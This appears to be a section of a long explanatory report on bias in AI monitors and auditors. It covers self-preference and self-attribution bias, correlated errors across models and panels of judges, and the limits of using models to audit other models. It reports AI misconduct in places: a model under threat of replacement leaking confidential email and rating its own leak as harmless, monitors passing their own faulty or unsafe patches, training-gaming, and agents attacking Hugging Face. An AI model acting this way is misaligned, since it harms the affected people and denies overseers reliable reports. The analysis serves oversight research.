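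GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 all favoured their own summaries, and GPT-4 could pick out its own with 73.5% accuracy. The researchers then trained GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 to recognise their own work, and the versions that recognised it best also preferred it most. On one of the two sets of articles, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 switched their preference when the researchers swapped the labels showing who had written what. Swapping the labels made no clear difference on the other set or with Llama 2. These early models were erratic judges. Llama 2 reversed 89% of its choices when the two summaries changed places, and GPT-4 reversed 25%, so the researchers averaged the results over both orders.

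Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri (2024), in *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, compared judges with people, using a collection of conversations in which users had voted for one of two models' answers. When users preferred GPT-4's answer, GPT-4 agreed with them 94.5% of the time. When users preferred the other model's answer, GPT-4 agreed only 42.5% of the time. The difference is their measure of bias:

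0.945 − 0.425 = 0.520.

GPT-4 had the highest score of the eight models they tested, and three models undervalued their own answers.

The researchers traced models' bias toward their own text to perplexity, a measure of how unexpected a model finds a text. Judge models gave higher marks to text with low perplexity, and a model's own text usually has low perplexity for that model. For most models, the preference was about as strong when another model had written the low-perplexity text. But the researchers could not obtain perplexity values for GPT-4, which had the strongest bias, so they could not test the explanation on it.

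Later work suggests that familiarity is only part of the explanation. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) examines judges that mark answers against a list of criteria. Among the answers each judge found most familiar, almost no self-preference remained on health questions (a ratio of 1.03, where 1 means none), but the ratio on programming tasks was still 1.48. It reached 1.88 for programs that the judge recognised as its own, which fits Panickssery and colleagues' original idea.

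If judges prefer familiar text, they should also favour models from their own family. *Diffusion Large Language Models as Judges* (2026) reports that researchers have generally found this, and *Who Judges Matters* (2026) cites work that still finds a family bias after adjusting for answer quality. However, *CAREBench* (2026), a test of how models handle risks to children, used several leading models as judges and found no strong sign that they passed their own family's answers more readily.

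The bias also varies by subject. Five of the six judges in *Diffusion Large Language Models as Judges* favoured their own answers, while Claude Haiku 4.5 had a measured bias near zero. An earlier study found that Haiku strongly favoured its own programming answers and marked down its own medical ones, so an average over many subjects can hide two opposite biases. A developer who wants to know whether a model is too lenient towards its own filters therefore has to test it on filters.

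### When the preferred answer is better

A model may rank its own answer first because it is biased or because that answer is the best. If Claude wrote the best of eight answers, a fair judge would rank it first, even if that judge were Claude. Counting how often models prefer their own answers therefore mixes bias with skill, and can make the strongest models look the most biased.

One solution is to test models on questions with verifiable answers. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (2025) uses these to separate legitimate self-preference, where the model's own answer is better, from harmful self-preference, where it is worse. Much of the self-preference of capable models was legitimate, but when stronger models did make a mistake, they showed more harmful self-preference than weaker ones. A strong model auditing a system it helped build may therefore be especially lenient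 towards the few errors it made.

Researchers can also hold the answer fixed and change the judge. Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, had eight recent models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, answer 620 questions that doctors had asked while treating patients. Each model then ranked all eight answers to every question without being told who wrote them. The measure of bias for one answer is

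average rank from the seven other judges − rank from the judge that wrote it.

If the other judges place Opus 5's answer fourth on average and Opus 5 places it second, the bias is +2. The average bias over all the questions was +1.22 positions. Every judge favoured its own answers, including those whose answers were among the weakest. In simulated consultations with patients, the bias was smaller, between 0.53 and 0.62 positions.

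This method controls for answer quality but not for differences in the judges' knowledge. Suppose only one of the eight models has information about a recent change to a drug's recommended dose. That model will give the correct dose and rank its own answer highly, and the method will count this correct judgment as bias. The method may also underestimate bias, because the seven other judges always include a second model from the same family, which may share the first one's preferences.

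In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested for self-preference without differences in writing style. They gave ten models the same 200 one-sentence ideas for a story and had each choose the 20 most useful. The models then scored their own and one another's choices on a seven-point scale. Seven of the ten gave their own choices higher average scores, but some models chose better than others, and two judges gave nearly everything the same marks. After excluding those two judges and adjusting for the quality of the choices and the strictness of the judges, the researchers found an average self-preference of 0.003 points. A simple program could identify which model had made a selection about half the time, compared with one time in ten by chance, so a lack of recognizable differences between selections doesn't explain the result.

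The two studies used very different tasks, but together they suggest that a blind judge responds more to a text's style than to its ideas. In the constructed example, the pathogen filter's code and test report both have a style that a copy of the builder may favor. The filter's list of search terms has hardly any style, so a copy that approves an incomplete list probably does so because the missing terms are outside its knowledge.

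### The same action in a different place

Self-preference depends on who wrote the text, whereas self-attribution bias is a model's tendency to judge an action more favourably when the conversation presents it as the model's own. *Self-Attribution Bias* (Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues, 2026) studied this effect by keeping an action the same and changing where it appeared in the conversation.

In the baseline condition, the model rated a piece of work included in the user's message in a new conversation. In the previous-turn condition, the work appeared as the model's own earlier reply, and the user then asked for a rating. In the same-turn condition, the model did the work and rated it in one reply. The researchers tested ten models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, including Claude Opus 4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.

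In the first task, models wrote patches for real bugs in open-source software and rated from 0 to 10 how likely the patches were to be correct. The researchers chose bugs that a weaker model had failed to fix, to get plenty of faulty patches. They ran each project's own tests to find out which patches worked, so the results didn't depend on any model's opinion.

They used AUROC to measure how well the ratings separated working patches from faulty ones. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen working patch has a higher rating than a randomly chosen faulty one, with a tie counting as half. A perfect judge scores 1, and a judge that guesses scores 0.5.

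When GPT-5 rated its own patches in a new conversation, the AUROC was 0.99, meaning that it ranked about 1 in 100 pairs of faulty and working patches in the wrong order. The AUROC fell to 0.92 (about 8 in 100) in the previous-turn condition and 0.89 (about 11 in 100) in the same-turn condition, because GPT-5 raised its ratings of faulty patches more than its ratings of working ones. If it had raised every rating by the same amount, the order would have stayed the same, and a developer could have corrected for the leniency by requiring a higher score.

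In the second task, which concerned security, the researchers planted comments in the software's files that appeared to come from its maintainers and encouraged unsafe code, such as insecure system commands. They kept only the patches in which the model had followed the bad advice, then asked it how risky each patch was or whether to approve it. In one setting, models were five times as likely to approve an unsafe patch when the conversation presented it as their own.

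The researchers also tested models that use a computer. In one simulation, a model under threat of replacement handled a company's email and could forward confidential documents to outsiders. Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated the risk of such a leak 9 or 10 out of 10 in a new conversation, but 0 when the leak was its own previous action. Large shifts towards greater caution were five to ten times rarer. In a separate set of 200 situations, half of them phishing or scam emails, the ratings shifted noticeably even though the model had not produced the actions.

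### Labels, reasoning and misleading tests

Telling a model that it wrote something had little effect on its ratings. Khullar and colleagues attributed the same unsafe patches to the model itself, to another model or to no one, and each model's average ratings typically differed by no more than half a point on the ten-point scale. Presenting a patch as an earlier turn in the conversation changed the ratings much more, even without saying who wrote it.

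Chae and colleagues seem to disagree, because all ten of their judges gave higher scores to a selection labelled "your own selection" than to one labelled as another model's, whether or not the labels were true. But both studies found small effects. The average difference in Chae and colleagues' study was about 0.4 points on a scale from 1 to 7, or 7% of the range, and half a point on a ten-point scale is 5%. Labels may matter more for story ideas, which have no right answer, than for a patch that a judge can check line by line.

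Khullar and colleagues varied how much hidden reasoning Claude Sonnet 4 could do before rating the security of its own code, and found that more reasoning did not consistently reduce the bias. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, however, reports that long reasoning reduced harmful self-preference. The results may differ because a judge comparing two answers to a math problem can solve the problem again, while a model rating its own patch can use the extra reasoning to justify it.

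Developers usually test their monitors on a fixed collection of actions, most of which another model or a person produced, so these tests can miss a monitor's leniency toward its own work. When Khullar and colleagues placed GPT-5's patches in Claude Sonnet 4's own turn and asked Sonnet to rate them, the AUROC remained 0.99. A developer who ran only this test would conclude that placing patches in the model's own turn was harmless, and might then set a pass mark that lets through many of the agent's own faulty patches.

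Models may be able to tell that the inserted work is not theirs. Anthropic's researchers reported on the Transformer Circuits Thread that some models can draw on their earlier intentions to distinguish their own output from text inserted in their turn. This ability would explain why models are most lenient towards work they really did. It would also make the leniency hard to reproduce in a test unless the model does the job from the beginning.

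These experiments used short conversations and simple prompts. An agent that has worked on a filter for nine hours and replaced most of its history with summaries could favor its own design more strongly, or be unable to tell who wrote what. All ten models are also at least a year old. The size of the effect varied between them, and it was sometimes reversed on essays that the models had not written. Claude 3.5 Haiku judged these essays 0.74 points more leniently when they were presented as its own, whereas Gemma 3 judged them 2.42 points more harshly. The figures of 0.89 and 0.92 are therefore a reason for developers to measure their own agents, but they are not an estimate of how those agents will perform.

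### Errors that models correct only for others

A model can miss errors in its own work even before anyone asks it to rate that work. In *Self-Correction Bench*, Tsui (2025) inserted the same mistake either into a user's message or into the model's own reply, then let the model continue. In the simplest case, the mistake is the claim that 1 + 1 is 3. A model corrects this claim when it appears in the user's message, but may stop without correcting it when it appears at the end of the model's own reply.

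Tsui calls this the self-correction blind spot and measures it as

1 − (success rate after its own error ÷ success rate after the user's error).

For example, a model has a blind spot of 64.5% if it reaches the right answer 80% of the time after a user's error but 28.4% of the time after its own. The average blind spot was 64.5% across 14 open-source models that do not reason at length before answering. They worked on trivial questions, school mathematics, and harder problems containing real mistakes by models. Claude Sonnet 4 had a blind spot of 41.4%.

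The models could correct the error when it came from someone else, so they did not lack the knowledge. Tsui blames their training data, which consists mostly of polished answers. In typical datasets of this kind, the median answer contained no words such as "wait" or "however" that signal a change of mind. Adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced the blind spot by 89.3%, and further training on about 5,300 examples that included corrections reduced it by 76%. Reasoning models, which learn from text full of corrections, had little or no blind spot. *Spectral Origins of the Self-Correction Blind Spot in Autoregressive Generation* (2026) points out that methods for improving self-correction do not explain why models have more trouble detecting an error in a word they produced.

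This is compatible with Khullar and colleagues' finding that reasoning did not help, because Tsui measured whether a model reconsiders without being asked, which reasoning models have learned to do. Khullar and colleagues explicitly asked for a judgment, so the model was already reconsidering, but it was still lenient. An agent could have overcome the blind spot and still rate its own work too highly.

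One of Tsui's smaller results matters more for audits than the 64.5%. Most of the experiments used inserted errors, but Tsui also took mistakes that models had made themselves and showed them to the same models as a user's text. The models caught only 4.3% to 10.8% of these mistakes. Some of the missed mistakes were probably beyond the models' knowledge, though Tsui's design cannot show how many. Moving real work into a new conversation can therefore help much less than the experiments with inserted errors suggest.

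### Remedies

The least expensive remedy is to have the same model review the work in a new conversation. Khullar and colleagues recommend this, and it had an AUROC of 0.99 in their coding test. *Cross-Context Review* (2026) develops the idea into a method that uses one session to produce a document and another to review it. The paper suggests that the separation works by making the model's errors look like someone else's, but it does not measure the blind spot directly. A new conversation also excludes any misleading text the builder read while working, but it costs more than continuing the original one and loses the builder's knowledge of the shortcuts it took.

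A fresh copy of the model that built a system still has the builder's preferences and gaps in knowledge. In Ansari and colleagues' study, the judge models had no record of writing their own answers, but still favoured them by 1.22 positions when ranking.

Hiding the author's name achieves even less on its own. When Ansari and colleagues revealed which model had written each answer, self-preference fell by a slight 0.094 positions, so hiding the names had not been reducing it. Hiding labels does prevent the small shifts that Chae and colleagues found, and it takes little effort. To hide authorship fully, a developer would also have to remove the style, for example by running all code through a program that standardises its layout and strips the comments. But comments often explain what the code is supposed to do, and an auditor without them may miss a fault.

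A developer could instead use another model, or several. Ansari and colleagues recommend panels of judges from different families. If one judge in a panel of eight places its own answer 1.22 positions too high, it moves that answer's average rank by only

1.22 ÷ 8 = 0.15 positions.

A panel of models reduces the effect of each member's bias, but not of a preference they share. A second model from the builder's own family is a weaker choice. *Chain-of-Models* (2026) describes tests in which judges received misleading cues, such as a hint about the answer the user wanted. An auditor from the same family recovered only a fraction of the accuracy lost to these cues, and which auditor from another family worked best depended on the type of cue. Changing the model also doesn't correct mistakes that different models share.

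When a program can check the work, developers can avoid lenient self-judgment by using the program instead of asking a model for its opinion. Khullar and colleagues ran the same tests on a patch regardless of who had written it. An agent could still write lenient tests for its own work, so the tests need to come from another source.

### Why self-assessment may work anyway

Anthropic appears to ignore all this advice in its self-assessment. Claude judges each conversation within that conversation, right after replying, which is close to Khullar and colleagues' previous-turn condition. They warned developers against choosing that format to save computing power, and two of the four researchers work at Anthropic. Yet Zhang and colleagues report that Claude Fable 5 flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier flagged, with a false-positive rate of 1%.

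The two findings could both be right, because the set-ups differ. Claude mostly judges users' requests, while Khullar and colleagues' models judged patches and actions they had produced. Claude was also trained to make these assessments, whereas the models in the experiments were only prompted to make them. A model that excuses its own replies would lose reward during such training, at least when the person or model supplying the right answers could see the problem. Even so, AI寒武纪 thinks the technique is poor at catching the AI's own misbehaviour.

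Because Anthropic measured detection at a fixed false-positive rate, leniency that lowered every score equally would not affect the result. Only leniency that favours bad work over good, as GPT-5's did, would reduce the catch rate. There is also no matching figure from a new conversation, so it is unclear whether the same trained model would have flagged more than 78% there.

Anthropic could get a first indication from data it already has. Claude records whether it refused each request, so the company could compare how often Claude flags harmful conversations when it refused and when it complied. If Claude judges its own work too leniently, it should miss more of the harmful conversations in which it complied. The comparison would not be conclusive, because Claude is more likely to refuse obviously harmful requests, which are also easier to flag.

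A proper experiment would need two versions of one model, one with the self-assessment training and one without. Both would write patches for bugs, and hidden tests would determine which patches were faulty. Each version would then judge its own patches twice, once in the conversation where it wrote them and once in a new conversation with the full transcript presented as a user's text. The researchers would set each judge's threshold to give a 1% false positive rate and compare the shares of faulty patches caught. They would then repeat the comparison on conversations that people had labelled for misuse.

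The experiment would not have to be enormous. With 500 faulty patches per condition and catch rates of about 80%, the standard error of the difference between two conditions is

√(2 × 0.8 × 0.2 ÷ 500) = 2.5 percentage points,

so chance would rarely produce a gap of ten points.

If the training removes leniency in general, the trained version will do equally well in both conversations, on both patches and misuse. If self-assessment works because the model is mostly judging other people, the trained version will show no gap on misuse but will still pass more of its faulty patches in the conversation where it wrote them. Anthropic could then keep using self-assessment for its customers' conversations but would need a separate reviewer for its agents' code. If there is a gap on misuse too, the company is missing some misuse in exchange for a check that costs very little to run. It might reasonably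 accept that loss for routine monitoring if it knew how large the loss was.

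## Whether a second model catches what the first one missed

A separate reviewer with no leniency towards the builder will still pass a faulty pathogen filter if it also doesn't know the slang term the filter is missing. Two checkers have correlated errors when they fail on the same cases more often than they would by chance. The value of a second check depends heavily on this correlation, which software engineers measured in human-written programs long before anyone used language models as auditors.

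### Twenty-seven programs for one task

In the 1980s, some engineers hoped to make software safer by having separate teams write versions of the same program and taking a majority vote of their outputs. Two separately written programs already controlled the slats and flaps of the Airbus A310, and the system disconnected if their outputs differed. Supporters also argued that a second version could replace much of the testing, because an output that both versions produced was almost certainly right. They assumed that programmers who worked separately would make different mistakes.

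Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested whether separately written programs fail independently, using programs by 27 students at two universities. Each student wrote a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor at an incoming object. Once a program had passed 200 acceptance tests, the researchers ran it on a million random inputs and compared its results with those of a trusted reference program.

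Most of the programs were very reliable. Six never failed, and 23 gave correct results on more than 99.9% of the inputs. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, compared with the roughly 127 expected if their failures had been independent, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026). On some inputs, eight programs failed at once.

Knight and Leveson had told the students not to discuss the work. The two researchers suspected that people working separately make the same mistakes because some parts of a problem are harder than others, and the students gave surprisingly similar answers when asked which parts had troubled them most. Supporters of voting attacked the experiment, and in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, the two researchers accused them of inaccuracies. Other researchers later replicated the result,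 though the rates of shared failure varied.

In June 2026, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus repeated the experiment with coding agents from five companies. The agents wrote 69 programs from the original specification, 23 each in Pascal, Python and Rust. Shape of Code calculated that independent failures would have coincided on about 6 inputs in Pascal, 57 in Python and 6 in Rust. The actual numbers were 426, 424 and 424, so similar that the agents probably made some of the same mistakes in all three languages.

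The agents' Pascal programs failed together about 71 times as often as independence predicts, compared with 10 times for the students' programs. This comparison makes the agents look worse than they were, because their programs seem to have failed less often. When failures are rare, very few coincide by chance, so even a few shared faults give a high ratio. In both experiments, everyone worked from the same specification, so an unclear sentence in it could have misled them all. An auditor agent that relies on the builder's description of the filter could be misled in the same way.

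### The chance that both checkers miss a fault

Suppose that two checkers each miss a fault with probability p. If their misses are independent, both miss it with probability p². To allow for correlation, count a miss as 1 and a catch as 0. The covariance of the two results is then the probability that both miss, minus p², and each result has variance p(1 − p). The correlation r is the covariance divided by the variance, which gives

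P(both miss) = p² + r·p(1 − p).

With p = 0.10, independent checkers both miss 1% of faults. At r = 1 they both miss 10%, so the second checker adds nothing. Ghanem and Al-Bander use a more general version of this formula for checkers with different miss rates:

P(both miss) = p₁p₂ + r·√(p₁(1 − p₁)·p₂(1 − p₂)).

A developer can reduce the number of problems that both models miss by choosing a second checker whose errors are less correlated with the first one's, or one that makes fewer errors. These aims can conflict because the most accurate models tend to make similar mistakes.

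### Models that choose the same wrong answer

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of more than 350 models. On one set of 14,042 multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Random choices among the three wrong answers would have matched a third of the time. Matching errors are especially harmful in an audit because there is no disagreement between the builder and the auditor to at least give somebody a reason to look.

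Models from the same company, or built on the same architecture, more often gave the same answer when both were wrong. So did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. A Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated connection between them. A developer choosing an auditor by brand would have considered the two independent.

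Shared mistakes also distort scores when one model marks another's work. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) had nine models judge written answers without an answer key. The judges gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after the researchers adjusted for accuracy. This makes self-preference one case of a wider preference for similar models. For example, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of the answers from its small relative Qwen2.5-7B as correct, but only 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, although Llama had scored 51% on a multiple-choice version of the test and Qwen2.5-7B only 41%.

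Goel and colleagues measured similarity as

(observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) ÷ (1 − agreement expected by chance),

where 0 means that two models agree no more than independent models of the same accuracy would. By this measure, models' mistakes became more alike as the models became more capable. A developer who upgrades both the builder and the auditor may therefore get a more accurate auditor whose remaining errors overlap more with the builder's.

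### Nine judges and two votes

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) measures how much independent information a panel of models provides. Nine models from seven families, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4o, read 1,000 pairs of sentences and judged whether the first sentence implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. A hundred people had already labelled each pair, and Kohli treated their most common answer as correct.

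The errors of two judges had an average correlation of 0.39. A formula from survey sampling converts this into a number of independent judges. The average of n judges' errors has a variance of

p(1 − p) × (1 + (n − 1)r) ÷ n,

whereas the variance for m independent judges is p(1 − p) ÷ m. The two are equal when

m = n ÷ (1 + (n − 1)r).

For nine judges this gives 9 ÷ (1 + 8 × 0.39) = 2.18. As n grows, m approaches 1/r, or about 2.6, so no number of similar judges would amount to three independent ones.

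All nine judges were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items, whereas independent judges would be expected to all be wrong on fewer than one. The panel was wrong in 9.1% of its unanimous verdicts, compared with about 0.02% for independent judges. The majority vote was right on 72.0% of the items and the best single judge on 71.8%. On two similar datasets, the best judge did better than the panel.

Choosing judges from different families barely helped. The correlation between two judges was only about 0.05 higher when they came from the same family, and the most correlated pair, at 0.60, was Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Telling the judges to reason step by step raised the average correlation to 0.46.

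Many items were ambiguous, so the most common human answer was not always clearly right, but ambiguity does not explain most of the overlap. On items where at least 80% of people agreed, the nine judges were still equivalent to only 2.67 independent ones. On RewardBench, a test in which models choose the better of two answers, they were equivalent to 1.99.

Ghanem and Al-Bander take the round figure of two votes from nine judges, which corresponds to r = 0.4375, and apply it to an audit. If each checker misses 10% of faults, then both miss

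0.01 + 0.4375 × 0.09 = 4.9%.

The second checker catches about half of what the first one missed, whereas an independent checker would catch nine-tenths. The two researchers caution that nobody has shown that auditors' errors are as strongly correlated as judges' errors.

### The newest models

Newer models seem to share more of their errors. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 on 400 pairs of answers from a version of RewardBench. Each model picked the better answer 91% to 93% of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, and they erred together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. Together, the three provided only as much evidence as 1.4 independent judges. The errors of leading models from different companies had an average correlation of 0.42, about the same as the 0.40 among three of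 Google's Gemini models.

Mistakes in the answer key may explain some of this. Three good models will all appear wrong when the key is wrong, and if 2% of the key's answers were mistaken, they could account for a quarter of the errors of a model that scores 92%. But the correlation was just as high, at 0.60, on a set of safety questions, which the same models answered correctly only 71% of the time.

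### Two reviewers and 150 planted errors

Judging pairs of answers is very different from auditing an agent's engineering. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) tested a task closer to auditing. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote ten programs, ten technical tutorials and ten presentation scripts. Claude then planted five errors in each, such as a false statement or a missing function. Reviewers in new conversations searched for the errors, and a program compared their findings with the list of planted errors.

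By Song's counts, one review by Claude found 56 of the 150 errors, and a second Claude review raised the total to 64. A second review by OpenAI's GPT-5.4 instead raised it to 85. The second Claude review therefore found 8 of the 94 errors that the first one missed (9%), while GPT-5.4 found 29 (31%). Claude and GPT-5.4 together still missed 65 errors. Two independent reviewers with the same success rates would have missed about 54, and by the general formula the difference corresponds to a correlation of 0.31 between the two models' misses.

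GPT-5.4 may have helped because it was a better reviewer rather than because it was a different model. Two reviews by GPT-5.4 found almost as many errors as one by Claude and one by GPT-5.4, and the difference could have been due to chance. Google's smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash did no better as an outside reviewer than Claude did reviewing its own work. The best choice also depended on the material. Claude had the better balance of correct findings and false alarms on programs, and GPT-5.4 did on tutorials.

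The experiment probably overstates the advantage of the mixed pair. Song compared the mixed pair with the best of the three pairs of Claude reviews. But Claude's first review was unusually good, and its other two found only 37 and 29 errors, which made the second review look weak. The planted errors were described in Korean, whereas many of Claude's reviews were in English, so the matching program may not have counted some of its findings. Song also could not check the records of Claude's reviews against the model's original output.

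### How an internal audit arrives at 5.9%

Ghanem and Al-Bander calculate what a company gains when its internal audit team uses a second agent from the builder's model family. They assume that each agent misses 10% of faults and that 90% of these misses come from a shared cause, such as a gap in the training data, that makes both agents fail. They also assume a 0.6 probability that the team reports a fault its agent has caught, because an internal team may not pass on everything it learns.

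Shared causes then account for 0.9 × 10% = 9% of all faults. Each agent separately misses a small proportion q of the other 91%, just enough to bring its total to 10%:

0.09 + 0.91q = 0.10, so q = 0.011.

Both agents miss 0.09 + 0.91 × 0.011² = 9.01% of all faults. Of the 10% that the builder missed, the second agent therefore catches

(10 − 9.01) ÷ 10 = 9.9%,

and the team reports 0.6 × 9.9% = 5.9%.

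All of these inputs are assumptions. If the shared part of the misses ranges from 80% to 95%, and the chance of reporting from 0.4 to 0.8, the result ranges from 2.0% to 15.7%. The calculation leaves out faults that the human auditors find themselves, so it estimates what the second agent adds, not how well internal audit works. It applies only to faults that leave a trace in the company's ordinary logs.

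The 9% in Song's experiment is close to the assumed 9.9%, but the experiment's flaws make this weak evidence for the assumption. Ghanem and Al-Bander assume that a second agent using another developer's model catches 50.9% of what the first one missed, well above the 31% that GPT-5.4 achieved. Their figures are more useful for comparing arrangements than for predicting how many faults an audit will find.

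### Why more copies stop helping

In the calculation above, running many copies of the auditor does not make up for shared gaps. A few copies catch nearly everything that one of them missed by chance, but every copy still misses the 9% of faults with a shared cause.

Ghanem and Al-Bander originally treated such a floor as a consequence of correlation. Taiko Toeda, who replicated their calculations, objected that the correlation between pairs of checkers sets only an upper limit on the faults that every checker misses. Two quite different patterns can produce the same correlation. In one, certain faults defeat every checker and the rest are easy. In the other, faults vary gradually in difficulty, so a hard fault defeats most checkers but not all of them. Ghanem and Al-Bander accept the objection and give figures for both patterns, using p = 0.10 and r = 0.4375:

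| Number of checkers | All miss, if some faults defeat everyone | All miss, if difficulty varies gradually |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 4.94% | 4.94% |
| 3 | 4.65% | 3.20% |
| 9 | 4.64% | 0.94% |

The patterns are identical for two checkers and differ only when there are three or more. So a developer who has compared models only in pairs cannot know whether nine models together would miss one fault in 20 or one in 100.

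Kohli's results for nine judges allow a rough test of the two patterns. The judges were wrong on 32.5% of the items on average, with a correlation of 0.391. For those values, the first pattern predicts that all nine would be wrong on about 16% of the items, and the second, gradual difficulty, predicts about 5%. All nine were wrong on 5.1%, which fits the second pattern much better.

However, those judges came from seven families. Copies of a single model may well be closer to the first pattern, since a term missing from the training data is missing for all of them. A developer could test this by planting faults, running ten copies of its auditor and counting the faults that all ten miss. Running more copies also produces more false alarms.

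### The evaluators of Claude Opus 4.8

Anthropic relied heavily on other Claude models to assess Claude Opus 4.8 before releasing it. The previous model, Opus 4.7, summarised Opus 4.8's training transcripts to screen them for worrying behaviour. It also scored how well Opus 4.8 followed Anthropic's constitution, the document that describes how Claude should behave. Claude Mythos Preview and a version of Opus 4.7 trained to help with any request probed Opus 4.8 in about 2,600 automated audit sessions.

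One criticism of this arrangement is that the evaluators may agree because Claude models share assumptions, which would make their agreement weaker evidence that the tests measured the right thing. Anthropic acknowledged that the constitution scores could inherit Opus 4.7's biases. It pointed to a test of whether the judge gave higher scores to work labelled as Claude's, and did not consider such bias a large influence. But a judge can ignore labels and still share the other model's errors. For example, if both models had learned to treat a certain kind of flattery as good manners, Opus 4.7 would accept it no matter who had written it.

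The criticism does not show that Opus 4.8 is unsafe, and Anthropic had some protection against shared errors. The UK AI Security Institute and Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents, ran their own evaluations, though on fewer scenarios. Mythos Preview, also a Claude model, pointed out a gap in the evaluations when it reviewed a nearly final draft of the system card. None of the evaluations tested for training-gaming, in which a model behaves well during training to avoid being changed.

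Critics have called for more varied judges, but the results for panels suggest that replacing Opus 4.7 with a leading model from another company would help less than one might expect. Anthropic would learn more by having people score a random sample of the 2,600 sessions, including ones in which the Claude judge found nothing wrong, and publishing how often they disagreed with the judge.

### Another developer's model

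Lower correlation between two models does not guarantee fewer shared mistakes. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) tested 15 open models on true and false claims, using simple classifiers that read each model's internal activity. Pairing models from different families lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With a second type of classifier, the correlation also fell, but the share rose from 8.4% to 8.9%. Some of the models that could be paired only with models from other families were less accurate than average, which cancelled part of the benefit.

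A weaker model can still reduce shared mistakes if its errors are different enough, but people then have to settle many more disputes. In Hossain and colleagues' tests, leading models were wrong 11% of the time on average, and smaller open models 34% of the time. The correlation was 0.44 between two leading models but only 0.07 between a leading model and a small one. The general formula gives the share of cases in which a leading model and a small one are both wrong:

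0.11 × 0.34 + 0.07 × √(0.11 × 0.89 × 0.34 × 0.66) = 4.8%.

Two leading models would both be wrong in 5.5% of cases, so the small model would catch slightly more of the leading model's errors than a second leading model would. But it would also dispute the leading model's correct answer in 29% of cases, compared with 5.5% for a second leading model, and someone has to resolve each dispute.

Outside models can also raise false alarms because they lack information about the builder's tools. In Song's experiment, a keyword search suggested that about 9% of the outside reviewers' false alarms came from gaps or biases in the models' knowledge. Most of these flagged a real feature or tool as nonexistent.

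False alarms can make the approved work worse on average. Suppose a developer has 1,000 code changes, of which 100 are faulty, and a first check removes 90 of the faulty ones. Of the 910 changes left, 10 are faulty, or 1.10%. If a second check misses the same 10 and wrongly blocks 45 good changes, the faulty share rises to 10 in 865, or 1.16%. Ghanem and Al-Bander cite Toeda's proof of the general result.

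### Fixed tests

A short program that compares the filtered data with a list of known dangerous pages shares no training data with either agent. In Ghanem and Al-Bander's calculation, adding fixed tests to an audit that uses other developers' models raises the share of missed faults that the audit catches from 50.9% to 85.9%. This again depends on an assumption, that only 5% of misses then have a shared cause. For kinds of fault that the fixed tests do not cover, the figure may stay at 50.9%.

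A fixed test may still use the same software as the builder to fetch data, and so share any fault in it. If the person who configured the builder also wrote the test, one misunderstanding of what counts as dangerous could affect both. Engineers also have to write and update a separate test for each kind of fault.

Some errors can be detected without knowing the right answer. Gorbett and colleagues asked models about pairs of opposite claims, such as whether 61 is larger than 72 and whether it is smaller. A model that accepts both must be wrong about one. If two models each accept both claims, they share an error, and a program can count such cases without human labels. After the researchers corrected for the models' tendency to answer "yes", this method exposed 30% to 78% of the false claims that both models accepted, depending on the dataset.

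A developer could ask two auditors whether each web page is dangerous and, in a separate conversation, whether it is harmless. Contradictory answers would give a minimum for the number of shared errors. But if both models consistently call a dangerous page harmless, the method will miss the error.

### People who repeat the check

People's errors seem to overlap less than models' errors. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions. For human forecasters, the correlation is typically between 0.1 and 0.3. Kohli estimated that ten people would provide about four to six independent votes on the sentence tasks, roughly twice as many as the nine models. That comparison may favor people, because their own majority had defined the correct answers.

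These studies compare people with people and models with models. For an audit, it would be more useful to know how often a person misses a fault that a model has also missed. This probably happens more often than chance would predict, since the students who wrote the interceptor programs all struggled with the same parts of the problem, and a biologist may miss a coded reference to a pathogen as easily as a model does.

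Human checking is also slow. At five minutes a page, a biologist would need about 17 hours to read 200 random pages that the filter had let through. If none were dangerous, the developer could be 95% confident only that fewer than about 1.5% of all the pages let through were dangerous. That is weak evidence that the filter works, since the pages it is meant to catch might make up only one in 10,000. The biologist could save time by reading only the pages on which the models disagree, but would then miss any dangerous page that every model had passed.

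## Whether AI auditors take the side of the agents they examine

Auditor agents learn about other agents mainly from transcripts, which often include the examined agent's own explanation of each step. If an auditor accepts a builder agent's reasons for leaving some slang terms for a pathogen out of a filter, it might approve the filter even if it knows every term. METR and Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to keep AI systems under control, ran into this problem in August 2026, when they relied on AI agents to investigate why other AI agents had attacked Hugging Face.

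### An investigation too large to read

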